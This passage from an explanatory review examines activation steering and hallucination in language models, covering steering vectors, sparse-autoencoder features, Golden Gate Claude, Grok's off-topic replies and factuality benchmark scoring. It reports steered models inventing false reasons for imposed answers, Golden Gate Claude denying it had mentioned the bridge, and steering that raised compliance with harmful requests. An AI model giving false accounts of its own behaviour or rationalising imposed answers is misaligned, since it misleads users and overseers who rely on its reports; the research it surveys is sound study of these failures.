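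Sometimes the steered model objected to a question but then answered as if its false premise were true. When asked about a cooking competition that does not occur in the fantasy novel *Mistborn*, for example, it apologised and then listed the challenges that the heroine faces in the competition. The automatic grader wrongly counted this response as an improvement.

These results fit how the vector is made. The same *v* goes into every answer, so it can't contain the year of each event a user might ask about. It can only change how the model uses what the model has already stored.

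Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, tested this more directly on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked each model every trivia question six times and counted the answer as known if the model was right every time and as unknown if it was never right. They then looked for prompts that made a model get known answers wrong. Llama 3.1, for instance, had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt told it to be truthful and accurate.

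Each model was steered with a vector pointing from its wrong answers towards its right ones, with a separate vector for each kind of error. This corrected 13 to 21% of the errors on questions whose answers the model had known, depending on the model and the prompt, but only 5 to 7% of the errors on questions whose answers it had not known.

Simhi and colleagues assumed that steering cannot add knowledge, and used this result to confirm that they had sorted the questions correctly. But the result also supports the assumption, because they had sorted the questions without steering. The few corrections on unknown questions may be lucky guesses, or facts that the model had stored but did not produce in six attempts. Even on known questions, steering left about four out of five errors uncorrected.

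A vector that promotes objections would do little to prevent the false answer "Burundi, 1972", because a plain question about where and when the genocide took place has no false premise to reject. A vector that steers towards correct answers could help a model that has stored Rwanda and 1994, but judging by these results it would usually fail.

### Invented facts about unknown names

Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025) argue in *Where Confabulation Lives* that questions about Harry Potter's map in the First World War are unlike most of what users ask, so they use more realistic ones. Their 1,510 prompts cover eight categories, including celebrities, proteins, airports, medicine and law. Some prompts ask about real things and others about invented ones that sound plausible, such as "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder".

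They recorded activations at layer 14 of 32 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model, at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They compressed these activations into a few components, each of which draws on only some of the original dimensions. They then computed the difference between known and unknown entities in these components, instead of using the plain average difference, and converted the result back into a vector for the full residual stream.

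A classifier trained on the celebrity prompts told known from unknown entities in the other categories with 95.8% accuracy. One trained on the medical prompts got only 51.2%, close to chance. A classifier trained on questions about the last letter of the same names, instead of requests for biographies, scored 50.3% on the other categories. The signal seems to appear only when the model needs facts about a name.

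Ardoin and colleagues then used the celebrity vector to steer answers in the other categories. Without steering, the model listed headaches, numbness and other early signs of Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder. Steering away from confabulation made it reply that the disorder appeared to be fictional. Steering towards confabulation produced a different list of symptoms, including changes in bone structure.

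Steering harder away from confabulation made the model invent facts about unknown entities less often. Steering harder towards it raised the rate at first, but then the rate began to fall, perhaps because the answers became too garbled to count. Moderate steering had little effect on whether the model answered questions about real entities, but at extreme strengths the model denied knowing them. Strong steering could also make answers incoherent, though less often with the compressed vector than with a plain average difference.

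The method also worked on two Qwen2.5 models, with fewer side effects in the larger one. It worked less well on Falcon-Mamba, a model without attention layers. In that model, only the direction found with the protein prompts carried over well to the other categories.

These results show that steering changes whether the model claims to know something, but they are weaker evidence about whether its claims are true. The judge, also a Llama 3 model, agreed with human labels 95% of the time. However, it was instructed to check only whether an answer contained information or admitted ignorance, so any confident answer about a real entity could pass. In one example without steering, the model put traffic at Hangzhou's airport at more than 1.5 million passengers a day, or over 500 million a year, which is several times the traffic of the world's busiest airport. "Burundi, 1972" would also pass,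 since it contains information about a real event.

### Hallucination as a character trait

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors to represent a model's character traits, among which they included hallucination and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter users and agree with them). According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method starts from a plain-language description of a trait, which an automatic procedure uses to obtain activations with and without the trait. The persona vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations at the layer where steering has the strongest effect. Steering with a negative *α* can suppress a trait, including one that fine-tuning has introduced by accident.

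The same vector can also serve as a warning signal before the model answers. Researchers take the activations *h* at the last token of the prompt and calculate how far they extend in the direction of *v*:

projection = (*h* · *v*) / |*v*|.

In the worked example, *h* = (3, 2) and *v* = (2, 1), so the projection is 8/√5, or about 3.6. For the steered activations (1, 1), it is about 1.3. When the projection is larger, the answer that follows tends to express the trait more strongly. Ardoin and colleagues likewise found a strong signal just before the first word of the answer, so the model's tendency to invent something may be measurable before it writes anything.

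Cheang and colleagues found that errors strongly associated with the subject look much like correct recall inside the model, so a vector for invention could easily miss an error such as "Burundi, 1972".

### Features that detect errors without controlling them

A feature that detects whether a model knows an entity may not be useful for steering the model. Vicentino tested this in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (2026) by repeating the search for features that respond to known and unknown entities on Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model with 27 billion parameters. The best single feature, in layer 31, separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814. A simple probe reached 0.887 and a probe based on the average difference reached 0.859, but the differences between the three were within the margin of error. Steering with the single feature did not help the model decline the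 right questions.

Vicentino also removed 200 features at once, about 0.3% of the total, and this induced confabulation. When another model, Claude, checked the answers about known entities, the share of wrong answers had risen from 62% to 77% and the share of right answers had fallen from 8% to zero. The remaining answers, presumably mostly ones in which the model declined to answer, had dropped from 30% to 23%. Removing these features changed the model's behaviour far more than removing 200 random features did, so the intervention looked successful when judged only by the size of the change.

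The comparison has limits, because removing features is a different operation from adding a vector, and a model that gets only 8% of questions about known entities right has little accuracy to lose. But it shows why a study of steering needs to count right and wrong answers separately, as well as refusals, for both known and unknown entities.

Some features seem to match specific historical errors. *HalluSAE* (2026) describes one that is active when a model gives "1993" in place of the right year, and another that is active when it gives a date four years too late. A later audit, *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), gives reason to doubt that suppressing such features would correct the dates. It took features that predict errors on multiple-choice questions and increased their activity by one, two and four standard deviations. The effect on the model's answer grew with each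 increase in only 51.8% of 8,256 combinations of feature and question, compared with 46.6% for randomly chosen active features.

Conversely, a vector that changes a behaviour may not represent the concept it is named after. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla made steering vectors for 950 concepts in a small Gemma 2 model and broke them down into sparse autoencoder features. The feature for the intended concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time. A vector that reduces confabulation might therefore do so by changing something else, such as the model's general tendency to be brief or to apologise.

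### Effects that reverse from one question to the next

Steering can backfire on many individual questions even when it works on average. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested a Llama 2 model and a Qwen 1.5 model on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about a model's personality and attitudes. For each question, they measured how much higher the model scored the option that showed the intended behaviour than the other option. They did this at seven values of *α* from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope of the line, which they call steerability, should be positive. In several of the sets, it was negative for almost half of the questions, so adding the vector made the intended behaviour less likely on those questions.

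Some of this variation came from the format of the questions. In one set, the model was easier to steer when the intended answer was option B, and in another when it was option A, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters when they made the vectors. Changing the instructions in the prompt made the vectors less effective on average, but they still worked reasonably well. The same sets of questions tended to be easy or hard to steer in both models, so the difficulty seems to depend more on the behaviour than on the model.

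Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found similar reversals with 36 of these sets. Steering moved the Llama 2 model in the wrong direction on about a third of all questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across individual sets. They also made seven versions of each vector, each from a different prompt format. The versions worked about equally well on average but often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

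Steering had larger effects and fewer reversals when the differences within the individual pairs pointed the same way as their average. In the worked example, the three differences have cosine similarities of 0.89, 0.99 and 0.80 with *v*, so their directions are similar. A later study, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), also attributes most of the unreliability to inconsistency in the directions of the differences rather than in their sizes.

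This is a particular problem for confabulation, because errors with different causes may not share a direction. Accepting a false premise, guessing about an unknown name and confusing two genocides could each require a different correction. The abstract of *Mixture-of-Steering Vectors (MoSV)* similarly criticises using one vector for every input, because this treats all hallucinations as one failure. The reliability studies mostly used multiple-choice questions about attitudes, and the models were small by current standards, so their figures may not apply to frontier models answering historical questions. They do show that an average improvement is a poor guide to whether steering will improve any one answer.

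Steering also adds the same amount whether or not it is needed, as *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out. Suppose a more careful model starts at (1, 1) in the worked example, so it already rejects the premise about Burundi and recalls Rwanda. Subtracting *v* moves it to (−1, 0), where it still rejects the premise but can no longer name the right country.

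## How steering for another purpose produces off-topic and false statements

A model can also make false statements when someone steers it for a purpose unrelated to truth, such as making it funnier or getting it to mention a bridge. At moderate steering strengths, the steered concept appears in unrelated answers, sometimes with made-up facts that connect it to the topic. At high strengths, the text becomes incoherent.

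### From a bridge to gibberish

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, that responds to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. When they held this feature at ten times its highest ordinary value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. In May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk for 24 hours to a version of the model with this single feature turned up.

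The public version mentioned the bridge in answers to most questions. Some of these answers were odd but not false. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, it recommended spending $10 to drive across the bridge and pay the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longs to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

The model made false statements when it described other things as if they were the bridge. In *Golden Gate Claude*, the software developer Simon Willison asked it for names for a pet pelican. Its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", because of the bird's "striking orange color and beautiful suspension cables". The model attributed real properties of the bridge to a pelican, much as "Burundi, 1972" attributes the place and year of one event to another.

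The model also made false statements about its own conversation. In *golden gate claude, round 1*, a transcript published by riceissa (2024), the model opens by welcoming the user to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the user later asks why it keeps mentioning the bridge, it denies doing so and says its first response only described views of the bridge, without mentioning it.

A later attempt to reproduce the effect in an open model shows more clearly how the answers change with steering strength. The experimenter steered the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model with a feature for the Eiffel Tower in layer 15 of 32, where activation vectors typically had a length of about 15. Adding the feature's vector at much less than half that length had no visible effect. At about half, the model began to mention the tower, but its answers became much less fluent and relevant. At higher strengths, it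 repeated fragments such as "E E E E" and no longer mentioned the tower.

The best steering strength also depended on the question. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by saying it was a large metal structure, but its ideas for starting a business contained at most a hint of French food and culture. At 11, the business ideas included the tower, but the answer to "Who are you?" became repetitive gibberish.

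Steering towards an emotion or attitude can have similar effects. Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (*Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, 2025) simulated a town in which language models played the members of two groups. They made one vector by contrasting statements that the reader feels physically or economically threatened by "Group B" with statements that deny any threat. They then asked the model how a member of Group A would react to everyday encounters with members of Group B.

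At a strength of 2, this vector raised the average hostility of the answers only from 1.31 to 1.59 on a five-point scale. At a strength of 5, the answers were about threat rather than the scene in the question. One answer to a question about seeing a member of Group B shopping for groceries included "I am not doing this out of fear for my life", though nothing in the scene was dangerous. Another answer to the same question broke down into repeated fragments such as "escal".

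### Scoring the concept, the instruction and the fluency together

Stronger steering makes the concept more prominent but can ruin the rest of the answer, so a useful score has to cover both. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, built a benchmark that does this for 500 concepts in each test. They steer a Gemma 2 model with 2 or 9 billion parameters while it responds to ordinary instructions. Another language model then gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for how well it includes the concept (*c*), how well it relates to the instruction (*i*) and how fluent it is (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

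*S* = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*),

which is zero if any of the three scores is zero. A fluent essay about the Eiffel Tower that ignores the user's question might score 2, 0 and 2. Its ordinary average would be 1.33, but its harmonic mean is 0. An answer that scores 2, 1 and 1 gets 1.2. For each concept, Wu and colleagues use half of the instructions to choose the steering strength and the other half to score it.

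Telling the model in the prompt to include a concept worked better than every steering method tested. Fine-tuning came second, and sparse autoencoder features were not competitive.

The Eiffel Tower experiment used the same scoring. At the best strength for the simple method, the steered model averaged 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. The harmonic mean of these averages is about 1, but the individual answers' overall scores averaged only 0.44 because many answers scored zero on at least one count. An unsteered model instructed to mention the tower in every response scored 1.67.

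None of the three scores measures truth. The suggestion about the pelican's suspension cables is fluent, responds to the request and includes the bridge, so it could get full marks.

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) raises a related objection to AxBench. The benchmark counts steering as successful when it brings in the concept, even where the concept is irrelevant or makes no sense, so it can't show whether a method changes only what it should.

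### What steering does to correct answers

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy directly, using 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge. They took three questions from each of its 57 subjects. Two Llama models answered the questions in 14 styles, including humorous, concise, empathetic and misleading, and wrote out their reasoning before choosing an option.

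The steering tool, Goodfire's Auto Steer, turns a plain-language request into a set of sparse autoencoder features and values for them. A judge model rated how coherent the reasoning was and how well it matched the requested style, on scales that go up to 5.

| Method | 8B model: correct | Coherence | Style | 70B model: correct | Coherence | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No style requested | 64.1% | 4.6 | 2.8 | 85.5% | 4.9 | 3.1 |
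| Request in the prompt | 66.2% | 4.6 | 3.0 | 86.9% | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Steering | 46.3% | 2.2 | 3.3 | 73.4% | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Both | 52.9% | 2.5 | 3.9 | 79.0% | 4.4 | 3.3 |

Steering lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about 18 percentage points compared with no request, and the larger model's by about 12. The drop varied widely with the style. The smaller model got 61% right when steered towards concision, 32% when steered towards humour, and 25% when steered towards an educational and accessible style, which is no better than guessing among four options.

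Not all of these errors were false statements, because an answer without a properly marked choice also counted as wrong. Such answers were usually incoherent. Answers with the highest coherence rating were right 70 to 90% of the time, and those with the lowest 30 to 35%. Much of the lost accuracy therefore came with confused text that a reader might notice.

Researchers at Anthropic had met similar problems when they turned features in Claude 3 Sonnet up and down to reduce social biases (*Evaluating feature steering*, 2024). According to Sprejer and colleagues' summary, the features had unpredictable side effects, and extreme settings made the output less coherent.

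Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, found a much smaller effect on reasoning. They used five methods to steer three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The aim was to increase harmful answers, or to reduce hallucination or bias. They then tested the models on 17 datasets and calculated what they call entanglement, the typical size of the changes they had not aimed for:

*E* = √[(1/*n*) Σ (*y*′ − *y*)²].

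Here *y* and *y*′ are the scores on one of *n* untargeted datasets before and after steering. Squaring the differences stops gains and losses from cancelling out.

Entanglement with reasoning stayed below 2%. Social behaviours, such as flattering users or prolonging the conversation, changed most, with a worst case of 76%. Milder steering may partly explain the smaller effect on reasoning. Siu and colleagues screened their steering settings by how much each one changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary prompts, while Sprejer and colleagues used whatever values the automatic tool produced.

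Steering against hallucination also shifted the models' political opinions. The Gemma model agreed more often with left-leaning statements and the Llama model with right-leaning ones. In one setting, the Llama model also became more biased and more likely to comply with harmful requests, although the method was meant to steer only where necessary.

Goyal and Daumé found another side effect of steering against one kind of hallucination. They steered models with up to 8 billion parameters to follow a supplied document when it contradicts what they had learned, as a model should when the document is a correction. The steered models remained fluent, did well on standard benchmarks and still answered correctly from memory without a document. But irrelevant or misleading passages more easily led them to wrong answers. A model steered this way might name Burundi because the prompt happens to include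 a passage about 1972, when it would otherwise have named Rwanda.

### Side effects across 67 behaviours

To find out whether such effects follow a pattern, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering towards one behaviour changes others, using a list of 67 behaviours that included thoroughness, concision and disclosing uncertainty. They tested three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters on 96 prompts. They applied each steering vector at five strengths that did not visibly degrade the text, and a judge model scored every answer for all 67 behaviours on a four-point scale. They measured the size of each side effect as the slope of the scores against steering strength.

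Between 33 and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points across the whole range of strengths. This is a small change for any one behaviour, but many behaviours changed together. A single pattern, ranging from terse answers to long, detailed and proactive ones, accounted for about 64% of the variation.

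The similarity between two vectors' directions only partly predicts how steering with one affects the other's behaviour. The best of several similarity measures explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. These measures give the same value whichever vector comes first, but the effects can have opposite signs. In the smallest model, steering towards thoroughness made answers disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26% had opposite signs.

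Ong and colleagues therefore estimated how a vector's influence would spread through the layers, using only activations from unsteered text. In 68 to 78% of the cases where their method flagged a large side effect, it correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease. These predictions could help developers decide what to test, but they would still have to run the steered model.

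Steering can also change style in ways that matter for accuracy. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (Adarsh, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared steered and unsteered answers from three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. The questions came from 11 datasets, mostly about attitudes, and a judge model scored 15 aspects of the text, such as formality, use of evidence and depth of reasoning. Scores changed significantly in 424 of the 495 combinations of model, dataset and aspect. The steered answers were more ambiguous, contradicted themselves more often and used more metaphors.

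Perplexity, a common check of how improbable a text is to a language model, missed most of this. Its correlation with the scores for individual aspects never exceeded 0.38. A steered answer can therefore pass a fluency check while giving less evidence or contradicting itself. However, the judge's scores are imperfect, since its agreement with a human annotator was only moderate for most aspects.

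Adarsh and colleagues then added a second vector to reverse the change in one aspect at a time. Across the six aspects they tried, this undid about 78% of the unwanted changes and kept the intended behaviour in about 93% of the answers. They had selected the answers whose scores changed most, so part of the recovery could come from errors in the judge's first ratings.

### Why moderate steering can produce specific errors

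Steering seems to do damage only partly by pushing activations outside the range that training prepared the later layers to handle. If that were the whole explanation, a random vector of the same length should do as much damage as a real steering vector. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) compared the two in five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters as they reasoned about yes-or-no questions. Strong random vectors changed up to about half of the answers, as expected if a model had started to guess, but vectors aimed at the opposite answer changed more. Random vectors also had less effect on the larger models.

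At the milder strengths Ong and colleagues used, steering in random directions shifted scores by only about 0.007 points. Activations leaving their usual range can therefore explain gibberish at high strengths, but not why moderate steering makes a model say that a pelican has suspension cables.

The content of such errors probably comes from the vector, which often contains more than its label suggests. Abdurahman and colleagues suspect that their threat vectors carried over context from their source statements, and that this context partly overwrote the scenes in the test questions. Even a single feature can be less specific than its name. According to *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, the bridge feature represents the bridge when its activation is very high. But Anthropic's own automatic rating classed a typical text that activates the feature as irrelevant to the bridge.

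A vector made for answers about history could have the same flaw. Suppose a developer wants answers about atrocities to sound more sombre and makes a vector by contrasting accounts of the 1972 killings in Burundi with cheerful travel writing. The vector would capture the difference in tone, but also other differences between the texts, including the country and the year. Steering with it could make the model more likely to say "Burundi" in answers about Rwanda. Using accounts of many different atrocities would reduce this risk.

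Steering may also weaken recall even if the vector contains no wrong fact. Before a layer of a Llama model reads the residual stream, it rescales the vector to a standard length. Suppose the added vector is *r* times as long as the original and perpendicular to it. By Pythagoras's theorem, rescaling then shrinks everything that was there before to

1 / √(1 + *r*²)

of its former size. That is 89% for *r* = 0.5 and 45% for *r* = 2.

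In the earlier example with invented numbers, "Rwanda" was 15 times as likely as "Burundi". If the rest of the model passed on the weakened signals in proportion, shrinking them to 45% would reduce this ratio to 15^0.45, or about 3.4. With only these two candidates, the chance of "Burundi" would rise from 6% to 23%, the same effect as raising the temperature from 1 to about 2.2. In a real model, later layers also respond to the added vector and may compensate for it, but the calculation shows how a vector unrelated to either country could make a rare error common.

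There is some direct evidence that steering can interfere with recall. Steering with Ferrando and colleagues' direction for unfamiliar names reduced the model's attention to known names. The losses on MMLU are also consistent with this explanation, but they could come from muddled reasoning as well as weaker recall.

### False reasons for an imposed answer

A steered model may also invent reasons for an answer that steering imposed. Cox and colleagues studied this with four kinds of yes-or-no question, including whether a sentence about history contains an anachronism and whether a sentence about sport is plausible. They took activations from just before the model began its written reasoning and made a vector by contrasting cases that ended in "yes" with cases that ended in "no". This vector predicted the final answer well on most tasks, with an AUROC above 0.9. It predicted the answer less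 well on logic puzzles, where the written reasoning helped most.

Steering with it while the model wrote often reversed answers that were originally correct. In one sports question, the steered model wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which made its wrong answer look justified. In another case, the steered model correctly stated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then concluded that "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

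Cox and colleagues had a judge model classify the reasoning behind these reversed answers. To check the judge's consistency, they drew a random sample of 200, which it had originally classified as follows.

| Reasoning behind the wrong answer | Number |
|---|---|
| False premises, from which the answer follows | 47 |
| True premises, from which it does not follow | 40 |
| False premises, from which it does not follow | 108 |
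| Judged sound, presumably by mistake | 5 |

Cox and colleagues call only the 47 cases confabulations, but 155 of the 200 pieces of reasoning contained at least one false premise. When the judge classified all 200 again, it chose the same category 81.5% of the time. Muddled reasoning became more common as steering strength increased.

The 47 cases are hard to explain as a general breakdown, because in each one the model produced falsehoods that supported a particular answer. The limes example suggests that steering can also change the conclusion without first changing the reasons. Cox and colleagues applied the vector to every token the model wrote, including the final answer, so steering may have changed some answers directly.

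False reasoning can change a model's answer as well as justify it. On the questions about anachronisms, deleting the model's reasoning changed 2 to 14% of its correct answers, but replacing it with false reasoning changed 52 to 78%. So when steering makes a model write a false premise, the premise itself may help cause the wrong answer, as happens when errors snowball in unsteered models.

The effect may be weaker in reasoning models. Cox and colleagues tested only one, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and steering changed hardly any more of its answers than random vectors did.

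A small demonstration with Google's 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 produced a longer justification. The experimenter fitted a formula that converts activations for true statements into activations for false ones, such as that the Moon is made of cheese, instead of adding a fixed vector. When the formula followed its training examples closely, the model wrote that the Moon was made of rock before changing this to cheese. A smoother version of the formula made the model answer with a confident yes and credit ancient Greek astronomers with a theory of a layered cheese sphere. A few printed answers from one very small model are weak evidence, but they show that a rationalisation can fill several paragraphs.

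### When a model notices the drift

Steered models sometimes correct themselves. The Llama model with the Eiffel Tower feature could say it was the tower and then retract this in the next sentence. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model sometimes stopped partway through an off-topic answer and produced a better one while the steering was still active. Smaller models did this less often. Switching off a group of features that respond to off-topic text made these restarts less common, which suggests the model has some internal check on whether its answer fits the question.

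A model can admit an error and keep making it. In riceissa's transcript, the user proposes a game in which the model must not mention San Francisco or the bridge. The model agrees, soon breaks the rule, and apologises when the user points this out. After several more rounds, it describes the bridge rising between rocky cliffs and says it can't avoid the subject.

A relevance check would also do little to catch "Burundi, 1972", because a country and a year are the right kind of answer to a question about a genocide. To reject it, the model would have to recall the correct fact, and steering may have weakened that recall.

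### Off-topic answers caused by an instruction

An instruction can also make a model keep raising the same subject, even when it is irrelevant. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began to bring up the false claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts, including some about baseball. xAI attributed the replies to an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before a user's message. The company said the change required Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI then published Grok's system prompts for outsiders to inspect.

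Grok's off-topic replies looked much like Golden Gate Claude's, although no prompt had told Golden Gate Claude to pretend to be a bridge, as Anthropic pointed out. An instruction is easier to trace, because developers can read the system prompt, compare it with the previous version and restore the old wording. The prompt is also part of the model's input, and some of Grok's replies included the claim that xAI had told it to address the subject. That claim isn't proof, since chat models can also invent explanations for their own behaviour. Golden Gate Claude had no such instruction to refer to, and it denied that it kept mentioning the bridge.

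A bad instruction may also be harder for readers to detect than bad steering. In the tests by Sprejer and colleagues, steering reduced accuracy and coherence, while requesting a style in the prompt left both essentially unchanged. A false claim caused by a system prompt can therefore appear in an otherwise accurate and well-written answer, without the repetition or broken sentences that often reveal strong steering.

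## Measuring factual errors, in general and in history

To count a chat model's false statements, researchers need questions with known answers, a rule for grading the replies and a formula that turns the grades into a score. Each choice can change the result. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a leading test of factual recall, Claude Fable 5.2 answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, but its "hallucination rate", as the test defines it, is about 57%. Few tests focus on history, and the most detailed audit of answers about atrocities covers chatbots from 2023.

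### Building a closed-book test

*SimpleQA*, the set of 4,326 short questions that Kalai and colleagues used in their experiments, comes from *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). Each question has one short answer, which makes grading fast and fairly reliable. However, a model that does well on such questions does not necessarily make fewer errors in long answers.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found that 119 of SimpleQA's questions were about the founding of Colombian municipalities, and that some reference answers were wrong or contradicted by other sources. They kept only one question per source document, removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics and compared sources. They also dropped about 800 questions because the websites behind them restrict how AI companies may use their content. The final set has 1,000 questions.

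Haas and colleagues deliberately kept the set hard. Among similar questions, they preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly, and finally they discarded questions that all three had answered correctly. This may have slightly skewed the comparison. GPT-4o and two newer Claude models scored significantly lower on the new set than on the old one, but the newer Gemini models' scores barely fell.

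Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, automated most of this work for the original version of *AA-Omniscience*. GPT-5 wrote 6,000 questions on 42 topics from authoritative sources, then revised or removed the ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so GPT-5 changed it to ask about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The questions are all in English, many of the sources are American or British, and the wording may suit OpenAI's models because one of them wrote it. Version 1.1, from October 2026, drops questions that had become too easy and corrects faulty ones.

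*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's 2,104-question test of closed-book recall. The researchers started with topics that many users had shown interest in, chose the least common of them, and required that Wikipedia contain the answer. They then kept the questions that were difficult for a group of open models.

Because all these researchers chose questions for their difficulty, the error rates on their tests don't apply to ordinary questions. A model that gets 12% of AA-Omniscience wrong does not have a 12% chance of placing the genocide against the Tutsi in the wrong country. The tests are more useful for comparing how much models know and how readily they guess.

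### Grading the replies

A second language model usually does the grading. It reads the question, the reference answer and the reply, and marks the reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. AA-Omniscience adds a grade for partially correct replies. When a model is asked for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. Jackson and colleagues also tell each model beforehand that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

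To find out where graders go wrong, Haas and colleagues had one grader mark each reply ten times at a high temperature, then read the replies on which its marks varied most. Numbers caused many of the problems. For example, one reply gave the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 as 2,111,532, and the grader marked it wrong because the reference answer was 2,111,578. Haas and colleagues added an acceptable range to each numerical reference answer. This change in grading alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4.

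Their ranges extend about 5% either way for the largest numbers. A question about the disputed death toll in Rwanda would need a much wider range. With a single reference figure, the grader would count some defensible answers as hallucinations.

The instructions for graders can also be inconsistent. In the original AA-Omniscience, "100.2 million" counts as correct when the reference answer is "100 million", but "28.1 million" counts as only partially correct when the reference answer is "28 million".

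Hedged answers are even harder to grade. SimpleQA Verified counts a reply as an abstention if it lists several candidates without choosing one, but as an error if it hedges and then settles on a wrong answer. "I am not sure, perhaps Burundi" would therefore count as an error, although it isn't a confabulation. The grader considers only the direct answer, so a model that correctly names Rwanda and then invents a peace treaty can still get full marks if the invention does not contradict the reference answer.

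### One set of answers, several error rates

Suppose we ask two models the same 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right and 35 wrong, and abstains on 5. Model B gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 40.

| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right / all | 60% | 50% |
| Share wrong | wrong / all | 35% | 10% |
| Share wrong among attempts | wrong / (right + wrong) | 36.8% | 16.7% |
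| Share wrong among answers that are not right | wrong / (wrong + abstained) | 87.5% | 20% |
| Net score | right − wrong | 25 | 40 |
| F1 score | 2 × right / (all + attempted) | 61.5% | 62.5% |

Only accuracy favours model A. Google's FACTS tests of recall and search report accuracy, which counts an abstention the same as an error. When Kalai and colleagues compared o4-mini with GPT-5-mini, they reported the share of all questions that each model answered wrongly. The "hallucination rate" that Artificial Analysis publishes is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that are not fully correct, including partially correct ones. The company's main score for the test is the net score.

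SimpleQA and its successor use the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Models with similar F1 scores can behave very differently. In tests by Haas and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 scored 28.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.2%, but Claude Opus 4 attempted only about a third of the questions and got 16% of the whole set wrong, while Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted nearly all of them and got 69% of the set wrong. Their net scores, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, would be about 3 and −41.

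The hallucination rate can rise as a model learns more, because it measures how often the model guesses when it doesn't have the right answer. A third model with 90 right answers, 8 wrong ones and 2 abstentions would have a hallucination rate of 80%, four times model B's, although it made fewer errors. A model that knows very little can also score well by declining to answer almost every question. In September 2026, the lowest hallucination rate listed on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters.

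The net score counts both knowledge and errors, but it assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. With a penalty of *k* points per error, model A scores 60 − 35*k* and model B scores 50 − 10*k*, so B is ahead when *k* is greater than 0.4. A user who can easily check the answers might reasonably set *k* below 0.4 and prefer A. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that always abstained would have a net score of 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested. Even the most cautious of those models declined only 58% of the questions.

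These formulas also affect the overall rankings that developers advertise. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the weight in the latest version of its general ranking, with 10 points for accuracy and 5 for not hallucinating. If the second part is one minus the hallucination rate, model A would earn 6.6 of the 15 points and model B would earn 9. That partly answers the complaint by Kalai and colleagues that popular leaderboards give no credit for "I don't know".

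### Scoring long answers

A biography or an account of a war may contain dozens of claims, some true and some false. In 2023, Sewon Min and others introduced FActScore, in which a language model splits a biography into short claims and a second step checks each one against Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. A model can get a perfect score by making one safe claim and stopping, so researchers at Google DeepMind added a measure of completeness to their method, SAFE, in 2024. SAFE checks claims with Google searches. If *S* claims have support and *N* do not, then

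*P* = *S* / (*S* + *N*), *R* = min(*S* / *K*, 1), *F* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

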